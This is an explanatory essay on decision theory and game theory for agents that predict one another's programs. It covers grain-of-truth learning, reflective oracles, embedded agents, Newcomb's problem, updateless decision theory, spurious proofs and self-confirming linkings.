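A refusal to give is harder to interpret. If Bob refuses to give and Alice then refuses too, she may be Selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is Selfish. To tell how likely each explanation is, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that cutting off this nesting after a few levels makes beliefs unstable and that the number of models grows exponentially. They assume instead that players who saw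 the same events know that they did. Alice and Bob can then both use the beliefs of an imagined observer who saw exactly the events they both saw.

The Reciprocator did well with this shortcut. In a population of ten with an error rate of 2.5 per cent, it became the most common type when each pair played at least three rounds. It also did well when players met only once but everyone could watch. But when players misperceived at least 7.5 per cent of actions, Selfish players took over. Players who misperceive actions form different beliefs but still assume they share them, so the shortcut no longer works.

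The simulated players also had a prior that covered exactly the types in the tournament, so the true type always had a positive probability. Real players usually lack this advantage.

### Priors that have to contain each other

A player can't easily write such a complete list when her opponent also reasons from beliefs about programs. Her prior should cover her opponent's program, which maximises expected payoff against a prior of its own. The opponent's prior should in turn cover her program, whose behaviour depends on the prior she is still trying to write.

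Adding a missing program to one player's list can make the other player's list incomplete. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens with two players. Suppose player 1's best program is not on player 2's list, so player 2 adds it. This changes his beliefs, which may change his best program to one missing from player 1's list. If player 1 adds that program, her best program may change to one missing from player 2's list. The players need lists that already include the best responses to beliefs over those lists.

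In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition that a player's prior contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to what the other players are actually running. This probability can be tiny. If it is *w*, the player's prior gives every possible course of play at least *w* times its true probability, so the expected total of her prediction errors, measured in bits, is at most log₂(1/*w*), however long the game lasts. For *w* = 0.01, the limit is about 6.6 bits. Because the total is finite over infinitely many rounds, her predictions must eventually become accurate.

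Kalai and Lehrer applied this to repeated games in which the players see all past moves and know their own payoffs. Each player has independent beliefs about the other players' strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. If every player's beliefs have a grain of truth, for any ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' behavior is within ε of what an approximate Nash equilibrium would produce.

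The theorem guarantees accurate predictions of what will happen, but not of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If a player and its opponent always cooperate, the player will come to predict the opponent perfectly without learning whether it would have retaliated against a defection. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who care only about the current round converge to mutual defection.

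Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The program *g*ₜ cooperates for *t* rounds, where *t* can be infinite, and then defects forever. If its opponent defects earlier, it defects forever from the next round. Each player believes that the other is running one of these programs. Once either player has defected, the other will never cooperate again, so both should keep defecting. The only remaining decision is when to defect first, so the best response is also one of these programs. However, the class is so small that it excludes even tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

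### Why larger classes run into trouble

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this is difficult to achieve with richer classes. Roughly, in many repeated games, if a player's beliefs let her learn to predict every strategy in a suitably varied class, no strategy in that class is a best response to those beliefs.

Matching Pennies shows why. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 runs a deterministic program *s*, and her prior covers a program *t* that runs *s* to find its next move and chooses the opposite. Against *t*, she loses every round. But because her prior covers *t*, she eventually learns to predict it, and a best response would then match its choices and win. Since *s* keeps losing, it can't be a best response to her beliefs. If the class contains such an opponent for each of its deterministic programs,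 none of those programs can be a best response to beliefs that cover the whole class.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained another negative result for players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They found games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, her opponent sees the action and may change his behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

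The argument about *s* and *t* assumes that *s* is deterministic. If player 1 tossed a fair coin, no opponent could reliably choose the opposite. But a player who maximises expected payoff has no reason to toss a coin unless her beliefs make her exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and it isn't obvious why they would.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a way to produce this indifference. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute itself. A halting oracle, for instance, answers whether an ordinary program will ever stop. A halting oracle doesn't help when both players have access to it, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

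A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where M always returns 0 or 1. The oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes.

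The third rule prevents a contradiction when a program is written to make the oracle wrong. For example, a "liar" program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

1. If 1 − *x* were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to say yes for certain. Then *x* would be 1 and 1 − *x* would be 0, which is a contradiction.
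2. If 1 − *x* were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to say no for certain. Then *x* would be 0 and 1 − *x* would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − *x* must be exactly 0.5. The oracle may answer this question at random, and it stays consistent by saying yes half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once. They then use it to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Scale an agent's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the utilities of the outcomes of its two actions. The agent writes a program that works out both outcomes and returns 1 with probability

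(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2

The program returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The outcomes may depend on other agents that use the same oracle.

In Matching Pennies, let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the players' probabilities of choosing heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1's question then becomes "Is *h*₂ greater than 1/2?", and player 2's becomes "Is *h*₁ less than 1/2?" If *h*₂ were greater than 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and *h*₂ would be 0, a contradiction. Similar contradictions rule out everything except *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 1/2. Both players are then indifferent, and the oracle's random answers determine their choices. More generally, agents of this kind always play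 a Nash equilibrium in a single-round game.

If both players want to match instead, each asks the oracle whether the other's probability of heads is greater than 1/2. It is consistent for both to choose heads, for both to choose tails, or for both to toss fair coins. The same ambiguity arose with two Copycat programs, which never halted. Here the players reach an equilibrium partly because they share an oracle that has already selected one of these outcomes.

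These agents still defect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, as causal decision theory recommends. The oracle lets them predict each other, but unlike FairBot, they don't base cooperation on what they predict.

### A class of strategies with a grain of truth

*Reflective Oracles* did not deal with learning over many rounds. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain-of-truth problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), including Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they claim to provide one.

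Their class consists of the strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy and a mixture of all the strategies in the class. A player can use this mixture as her belief about an opponent, and the class also includes best responses to such beliefs. It is therefore complete, unlike the players' lists above. Nachbar's kind of counterexample needs a program that does the opposite of another, and it fails here because the other program's move may depend on one of the oracle's random answers.

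Wyeth and colleagues use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so players who know the repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also show that players who don't know the game's rules or payoffs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game is computable and the players use Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. This makes the players try actions that they might otherwise avoid.

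The strategies are limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close the latest guess is. For example, a computer can guess whether a program halts by running it, answering "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on. The guesses are eventually right, but while the program is still running, nobody can tell whether "no" is the final answer. A player using these strategies could therefore get as close as she liked to the ideal probabilities, but she generally couldn't tell how close she was.

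### Agents that predict their own actions

In all the models above, except the copy assumption, the player's beliefs about her opponent stay the same while she considers what to do. Meulemans and colleagues drop this feature. Their agents have beliefs over "universes", each of which specifies what the agent will do and how everything else, including other agents, will behave, so an agent that starts to take an action learns something about which universe it is in.

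Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the agent's action, and λ a universe with current weight *w*(λ | *h*). After the action, the weight becomes

*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) · λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

λ(*a* | *h*) is the probability that universe λ assigns to the action, and ρ(*a* | *h*) is the average of this probability over all universes. The agent uses the new weights to predict what the others are doing at the same moment, and chooses the action with the best predicted result. This is evidential reasoning. The agent treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in, and doesn't suppose that the action changes anyone's code, since the programs in each universe are fixed.

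Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Each agent assigns prior probability α to the other running the same program, and probability 1 − α to the other's program being an independent draw from the same distribution.

Let *c* be the probability that a program drawn from this distribution cooperates in the first round. If the agent cooperates, it assigns probability α + (1 − α)*c* to the other agent cooperating. If it defects, it assigns probability (1 − α)*c*. The difference is α, whatever *c* is, so with the payoffs used here the agent should cooperate when α exceeds 1/3. (With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, α must exceed 1/2.) The agent thus derives *a* − *b* from its prior, instead of having to judge directly how similar the two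 agents are.

The agents also learn from their shared history. Suppose that α is below the threshold and both have defected in every round so far. Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn program would have defected throughout, given a defecting opponent. If the agents are copies, only one draw needs to have this property, so the hypothesis gave the record a probability of *m*. If they are independent, both draws need it, and the probability was *m*². The probability that they are copies is now

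α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

If α is 0.1 and *m* is 0.3 after two rounds, this is about 0.27, and both agents defect again. If *m* falls to 0.2 after the third round, this rises to about 0.36, and both cooperate in the fourth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that they then keep cooperating. But if programs that never stop defecting against a defector have a total prior probability of 0.3 or more, *m* can't fall below 0.3, and the two identical agents defect forever. The prior therefore determines whether the agents ever cooperate, even though both reason in the same way and see the same history.

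### What a simplicity prior says about similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues use a simplicity prior, which gives each program M the weight 2^(−K(M)), where K(M) is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. Every program gets a positive probability, but each extra bit halves the weight. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff.

A simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents, because a description can be shorter if its parts have something in common. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe one agent's program and 10 bits to specify that the other agent uses the same one. The pair then takes about 110 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated 100-bit programs take about 200. Pairs of programs that share only some parts fall in between. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a simplicity prior, the agent's own program always carries some information about its environment,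 which may contain other agents.

They also suggest that simplicity supports a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares individual universes, while α depends on the total weight of each kind. Each unrelated program is unlikely to be the other agent's, but there are very many of them. With the agent's own program fixed, all the unrelated candidates together can have a weight of up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, against 2⁻¹¹⁰ for the copy. In that case α is only about 0.001, and it depends on the 10 bits needed to specify a copy, not on the 100 bits saved by not describing a second program.

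A history of matching moves can sometimes, but not always, make up for a small α. Suppose that "always defect" takes 8 bits to describe. If the agents have only ever defected, the copy hypothesis competes with an unrelated program with a weight of at least 2⁻⁸, while specifying a copy has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The odds in favour of a copy are then at most 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2. This is less than 1/3, so the agents would never start to cooperate. The bit counts are invented, and the calculation ignores partial similarity, which would help cooperation. Still, it suggests that weighting programs by simplicity isn't enough to guarantee cooperation between identical agents, because constant defection is simple too.

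The lengths also depend on the description language. A language with a short command for "the same again" would make copies more probable, and one with a short command for "defect" would do the same for defectors. The choice of language matters less for prediction as observations accumulate, but it can matter a great deal for a player who has to act in the first round.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

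Meulemans and colleagues call the outcome of this kind of learning a subjective embedded equilibrium. It requires each agent's policy to be a best response to that agent's beliefs, when the agent treats its actions as evidence in the way described above. It also requires each agent's predictions about the course of play, including its own actions, to match what happens. In the approximate version, the predictions may be off by up to ε.

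They prove that, for any ε above zero, the agents reach an approximate equilibrium of this kind after a finite time, with probability greater than 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that:

- the agents play an infinitely repeated game, see all past moves and know their own payoffs;
- each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, which must now cover its own program as well as the others';
- each agent gives positive probability to every possible history and every action of its own, since otherwise it couldn't say what an action would be evidence of; and
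- each agent computes an exact best response to its beliefs.

If the agents' priors treat their own programs as independent of everyone else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and the agents approach a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise they may reach outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, when each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does so itself, both cooperate and see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

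But a belief can be wrong even if no observation contradicts it. Suppose an agent with α = 0.4 plays repeatedly against CooperateBot. Since 0.4 is above 1/3, the agent cooperates in the first round, and so does CooperateBot. Each round of matching moves gives the agent more reason to think it is facing a copy. It earns 2 per round and never discovers that it could have earned 3 by defecting.

The problem is worse when the agents also have to learn what their payoffs are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be catastrophic. It would then never depart from the policy and never find out that it was wrong. The same is true of the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium. So even if we know that agents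 will converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, we can predict very little about what they will do unless we also know their priors.

### Beliefs about code without access to it

These agents cooperate for a different reason than FairBots, which respond to each other's code. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, agents don't read each other's code, and an agent's move doesn't affect what the other does in the same round. If only one of two cooperating copies defected, it would get a payoff of 3 in that round. Each copy cooperates because it regards its own defection as evidence that the other is defecting too.

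The framework has the advantage of applying to agents that can't show each other their code. It also doesn't require measuring how similar the agents are, since each agent infers this from its prior and the history of play. The disadvantage is that an agent can be mistaken about the similarity, as in the example with CooperateBot. A FairBot that finds a proof that its opponent cooperates can't be wrong in the same way, as long as the proof system is sound.

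### How far the constructions are from computable

If a player has a short list of programs and knows how each responds, she can update her beliefs with a few multiplications. The assumption about shared observations helped Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues run their players on ordinary computers too. The more general constructions are idealisations.

No program can compute the simplicity prior exactly. A computer can search for shorter descriptions of a program and raise its weight whenever it finds one, but it can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. Choosing the best policy under such a prior is even harder to compute. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does this with a simplicity prior over environments. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI isn't even limit-computable, although an approximately optimal version is.

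AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own prior, so two AIXI agents fall outside each other's priors. This is the grain of truth problem, and agents with a simplicity prior over computable universes have it too. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One extends the reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues to agents that predict themselves. These agents may have different priors and can plan over an unlimited future, and at least some reflective oracles are limit-computable. However, if a program might never give an answer, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either answer arbitrarily, which distorts the prior.

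The other solution is a new device, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of a single mixture over all programs of a restricted kind, and those programs can consult the same oracle. The inductor leaves out the probability of programs that never produce an output, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original idea. But all agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every prior that a computer can approximate from below, but they do not establish whether it is unique.

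## Deciding after one's own code has been read

In most of the calculations so far, the player chose her program before anyone read it. In Newcomb's original problem, she starts to deliberate only after the predictor has filled the boxes, when her program is already in place. She can still have beliefs about which program the predictor runs, but it is less clear that these beliefs give her a reason to take only one box.

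### The fixed-distribution objection

Suppose she gives probability 0.1 to a predictor that has read her program and is right about it six times in ten, 0.45 to one that always fills the opaque box, and 0.45 to one that never does. The table shows the average payoff of each act for each kind of program she might have been running when the predictor made its forecast.

| | She runs a one-boxing program | She runs a two-boxing program |
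|---|---|---|
| Probability that the box is full | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Take only the opaque box | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| Take both boxes | $511,000 | $491,000 |

When she was choosing a program, she compared $510,000 for one-boxing with $491,000 for two-boxing. Now she has to compare the two figures within each column, because nothing she does can move her to the other column. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each column, so it is worth $1,000 more even if she doesn't know which column she is in.

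The comments on the LessWrong post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* contain a general version of this objection. (ADT is ambient decision theory, a relative of UDT.) One commenter describes a CDT agent as assuming a probability distribution over the outputs of all computations except itself, then choosing the output with the highest expected utility. With any reasonable distribution, such an agent two-boxes and defects against its twin. Better information about the other party's code would improve the distribution, but the agent would still hold it fixed while comparing acts.

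The post divides an agent into a Simulator, which runs other functions for a limited number of steps, a Correlator, which looks for proofs that two functions return the same value, and an Executive, which uses their results to choose an action. It attributes the difference between CDT and UDT to the Correlator, which a CDT agent lacks. However much computing power a CDT agent has, it can't find out what its copy will do by running it, because the copy would run a copy in turn. It therefore treats the copy's output as an unknown unrelated to its own. A UDT agent can prove that its own function and its copy's return the same value without running either.

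The objection applies only if the predictor runs a separate function, though its code may be identical to the agent's. If the world's code instead calls the agent's own function twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice, even a CDT agent controls both calls and takes one box.

### The player may be the simulation

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, another LessWrong post, develops this exception into an argument that CDT recommends one box. Suppose the predictor scans the player, simulates her facing a fake version of the problem, and fills the real boxes according to what the simulation chooses. The simulation's choice then causally affects what goes in the real boxes. If the player can't tell whether she is the simulation, her own choice may have that effect.

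The post assumes that she gives probability 1/2 to being the simulation, and that she would want her real counterpart to get as much money as possible even if she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, she considers her real counterpart equally likely to take one box or two. If she is real, she considers the box equally likely to be full or empty. The table shows the expected payout to the real player.

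| | If she is the simulation | If she is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Take both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

One-boxing therefore gains $499,500. The even guesses about her counterpart and about the box add the same amounts to both acts, so only her credence in being the simulation matters. If this credence is *c*, one-boxing gains

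1,000,000*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*)

which is positive whenever *c* exceeds 1/1,001. The same reasoning would make a CDT agent pay in the counterfactual mugging, if the predictor simulates her only when the coin lands on the side that might earn her the prize.

Some commenters doubted that this is still causal decision theory, since it appears to let a choice affect an earlier prediction. Another commenter replied that the real and simulated players are two people making two decisions, and that only the simulated player's decision affects the prediction. A player's uncertainty about which one she is resembles that of someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Such uncertainty poses no special problem for causal decision theory.

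The assumption about what she cares about is harder to defend, and the post concedes that the argument may fail there. If she cared only about her own winnings, her choice would matter to her only if she were real, since a simulated player's boxes contain no real money. She should then take both boxes.

The argument also fails if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. The post argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because an agent could defeat the predictor by basing its choices on any internal process the predictor couldn't predict. But predicting a process doesn't require running it. FairBot, for example, predicts that its opponent will cooperate by finding a proof. If the predictor has proved that the player's program takes one box without simulating her, she can be sure that she is real, so *c* is 0 and taking both boxes is again better by $1,000.

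Her beliefs about the predictor's program matter here because they determine *c*. If she gives probability 0.1 to a predictor that simulates people accurately, and divides that equally between being the simulation and being real, *c* is 0.05 and one-boxing gains $49,050. She doesn't need an opinion about how the other possible predictors work, as long as they don't simulate her.

### Treating the act as evidence about shared code

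An evidential decision theorist can take one box without supposing that she might be a simulation. In the first table, taking one box is evidence that she was already running a one-boxing program. If her act reveals her program for certain, she assigns probability 0.51 to a full box given that she takes one box and 0.49 given that she takes both. She then compares $510,000 with $491,000, as she did when choosing a program.

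This evidence no longer matters once she knows what the other party has done. Oesterheld illustrates this in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each reply to a letter with C or D. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all choose C and $5 if all choose D. Under EDT, a player should choose C if doing so raises each other player's probability of choosing C by more than 5/38, or about 0.13.

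A player writes C, for cooperate, on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting replies, tells her that eighteen of the other players will defect and one will cooperate. Her own choice is now almost no further evidence of what they will do. She would get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. It would also recommend defecting if he had predicted that all the others would cooperate, since she would get $43 instead of $38. If he gives every player a prediction, they all defect and get $5 each. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", since a player's choice is stronger evidence about the others' choices when she doesn't already know what they will do.

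If the report is less reliable, a player's own choice still gives her some evidence about what her twin did. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks her twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that her choice will match the twin's nine times in ten. Someone then reports that the twin has defected. If such reports are right 90 per cent of the time, whatever she chooses, the probability that the twin cooperated is 0.5 if she cooperates and about 0.01 if she defects. The difference is still above 1/3, so she should cooperate. If the reports are right 99 per cent of the time, the probabilities are about 0.08 and 0.001, and she should defect.

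The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. A player who can see the million learns nothing about it from her own choice, so EDT tells her to take both boxes. A predictor who foresees this will leave the large box empty.

Even before any report arrives, an agent's act is evidence only about agents who decide for the same reasons. Oesterheld gives the example of playing against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality. A player who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing from that choice about what the others will do.

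He uses a similar point to answer a common objection to EDT. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, while gum protects the throat. In a study of people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers died, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend giving up gum. But the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who gives up gum because of an argument about the study may learn nothing about her genes from that choice, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on.

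### Updateless decision theory

The postal worker can do no harm if all the players have committed in advance to ignoring him. Updateless decision theory (UDT) builds such a commitment into how an agent decides. The agent asks which policy, or rule for turning inputs into outputs, would have been best according to her prior, and follows it. She treats her choice as fixing every computation of the policy, including the predictor's earlier one. A UDT agent therefore takes one box even if she can see the million, and cooperates whatever the postal worker says.

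A CDT agent who expected such problems would also want to commit herself in advance, as she would when choosing a program. But Oesterheld points out that she would do so only for predictions based on a future version of herself. If the predictor has already examined her, a commitment made now has no causal effect on what it found. UDT makes no exception for such cases, so a UDT agent sometimes follows a policy that she can see will cost her money. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, she hands over $100 after learning that she has lost the coin toss.

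To follow UDT, an agent must work out which parts of the world depend on her policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of what would follow from its choice, as cousin_it's agent does. Nobody has to tell the agent where her copies are or which predictors have studied her, because a proof about the consequences of a policy has to include their effects.

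The discussion of CDT and UDT as constant programs shows why something this general may be needed. A commenter objected that running functions and comparing their source code wouldn't be enough to find every correlation. For example, proving that f() + g() equals g() + f() when both functions are too hard to evaluate requires the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. The post's author derived that rule by comparing the code of suitably chosen functions, but conceded that the agent would then have to examine arbitrary code, including code that isn't in the problem.

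The order in which the agent reasons also matters. Suppose the predictor runs almost the same code as the agent, but with less computing power, and leaves the box empty unless it can prove that she takes only one box. If the agent first uses her extra power to simulate the predictor, she knows what is in the box before she decides, and may then take both. The post suggests that she start with short searches and gradually lengthen them. She should then prove that her output equals the predictor's before she works out what the predictor's output is.

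### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that looks for proofs about its own behaviour can reason its way to a bad choice even when there is no predictor. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. *5-and-10*, a wiki page, informally describes how it might go wrong. The agent assumes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so on this assumption $5 must be more than $10, and it takes the $5.

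In the formal version, the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of what each action would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5.
2. Since it takes the $5 and gets $5, the first half of P is true.
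3. The second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if the agent finds a proof of P, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, and P is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof. Since the search has a limit, the argument needs Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which applies when the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues call the statements the theorem covers "potentially self-fulfilling". Two DupocBots cooperate for the same reason that this agent takes the $5.

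A spurious proof can also lead an agent to take both boxes again. Suppose the agent acts on a proof of the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000, and if it takes one, it gets nothing". It then takes both boxes. A perfect predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 and the statement is true.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and shows how someone else could exploit it. The agent in this example receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and takes the action it shows to be best. A malicious search procedure looks only for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, which the agent checks and accepts. According to a comment under *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, the malicious procedure differs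 from an ordinary search only in rejecting natural proofs. An ordinary search accepts any proof, so it may find a natural one first.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the usual remedy, an agent that defies any proof about what it will do. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. PA easily proves that taking the $10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which we have just ruled out. The spurious statement therefore has no proof either, or at least none short enough for the agent's first search to find this consequence.

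*Embedded Agency* argues that a realistic agent doesn't avoid the problem just because it is never completely certain of anything. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95 per cent. A complicated world doesn't put spurious proofs out of reach either, because they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict. The problem arises because an agent with fixed code returns only one output, so to compare its options it has to ask what would follow if the code returned something that, as a matter of logic, it doesn't return.

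### Hoang's theorem

Hoang (2020) avoids this difficulty in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* by assuming that the player is never certain what she will decide. He divides her into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which acts. The epistemic system doesn't fully know how the decision system works, so it gives one-boxing a probability *p* that is strictly between 0 and 1. The conditional expectations for both acts are then well defined.

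In Hoang's version, the predictor estimates from its data the probability ω that the player will take one box. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ω, and fills the opaque box if the coin lands heads. The player doesn't know ω but assigns it a variance σ². Let *r* be the sum in the transparent box and R the large prize.

Hoang assumes that the player believes three things about the predictor: that it reasons by Bayes' rule, that it has the same prior as she does, and that its data include all of hers. Under these assumptions, he proves that she expects at least as much from one box as from two exactly when

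*r*/R ≤ σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The proof takes four steps.

1. If the player learned ω, she would adopt it as her own probability of one-boxing, because the predictor shares her prior and knows everything she knows. Her present probability *p* is therefore the average value of ω.
2. Given ω, the coin toss and her decision are independent, and each favours one-boxing with probability ω. The probability that she takes one box and finds it full is the average of ω², which is *p*² + σ². Dividing by *p* gives the probability that the box is full if she takes only that box, *p* + σ²/*p*.
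3. The overall probability of a full box is *p*. The probability that it is full if she takes both boxes must then be *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*).
4. The difference between these two probabilities is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Taking one box is at least as good when this difference, multiplied by R, is at least *r*.

With Newcomb's sums, *r*/R is 0.001. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the player thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Then σ² is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.04, so taking one box is worth $520,000 and taking both is worth $481,000. If she instead thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, the right-hand side is 0.0004, so taking one box is worth $500,200 and taking both is worth $500,800.

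The result therefore depends on how much more the player thinks the predictor knows about her than she knows about herself. If she thinks it has exactly her data, σ² is 0 and she should take both boxes, however large the prize. This is the case for a player who has studied her own code as thoroughly as the predictor has but still can't tell what the code will do. If she thinks the predictor's data leave it almost certain of her choice, the right-hand side approaches 1 and she should take one box whenever R is greater than *r*.

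Hoang's "counterfactual" preferences compare expected rewards conditional on each act, as EDT does, so a causal decision theorist can accept every step of the theorem's proof and still take both boxes. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the player and predictor each have information that the other lacks. Hoang considers this the most realistic case and leaves it open, although he expects one-boxing to look better the more the predictor knows. If the player's prior differs from the predictor's, he suggests giving the player a belief about the predictor's prior, and conjectures that one-boxing would still be preferable if the predictor were sufficiently well informed.

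### Beliefs that come true if both agents hold them

So far the player has had to discover how her decision is connected with the other party's. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) considers connections that agents can create by believing in them. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true.

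In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, if both players believe that they will make the same decision, both cooperate, as in the superrational argument, and their belief is true. If both believe that they will make opposite decisions, each expects −1 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Both therefore defect, which makes their belief false.

Armstrong notes that CDT can also be seen as a self-confirming linking. If each player believes that the other will maximise utility as though their decisions were independent, both defect, as each expected. So either of two beliefs would come true if both players held it, and the two lead to different outcomes. Armstrong recommends agents that look for self-confirming linkings, adopt them with any agent that would do the same, and then maximise expected utility on the assumption that the linking holds. He presents this as a practical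 way to secure certain gains, but does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

"We will decide alike" is not always self-confirming, as Armstrong shows with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone tosses a coin and wakes one agent if it lands heads or two if it lands tails. The agents can't tell which case they are in, and both want to raise money for the same cause. Each may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If they decide alike, a price of £*x* brings the cause an expected profit of

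½ · 2(1 − *x*) + ½ · (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so they should buy at any price below £2/3. Now suppose that each agent has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more.

At a price of 67 pence, agents who assume that they will decide alike might not do so. One who doesn't care about the colour would refuse, because she would expect to lose a fraction of a penny, while one who likes it would buy. Without the assumption, each counts only her own coupon, which is worth 50 pence on average, or 55 to someone who likes the colour. Neither then buys, so they decide alike only because they didn't assume that they would. At prices below £2/3, or more than 5 pence above it, agents who assume that they will decide alike do so.

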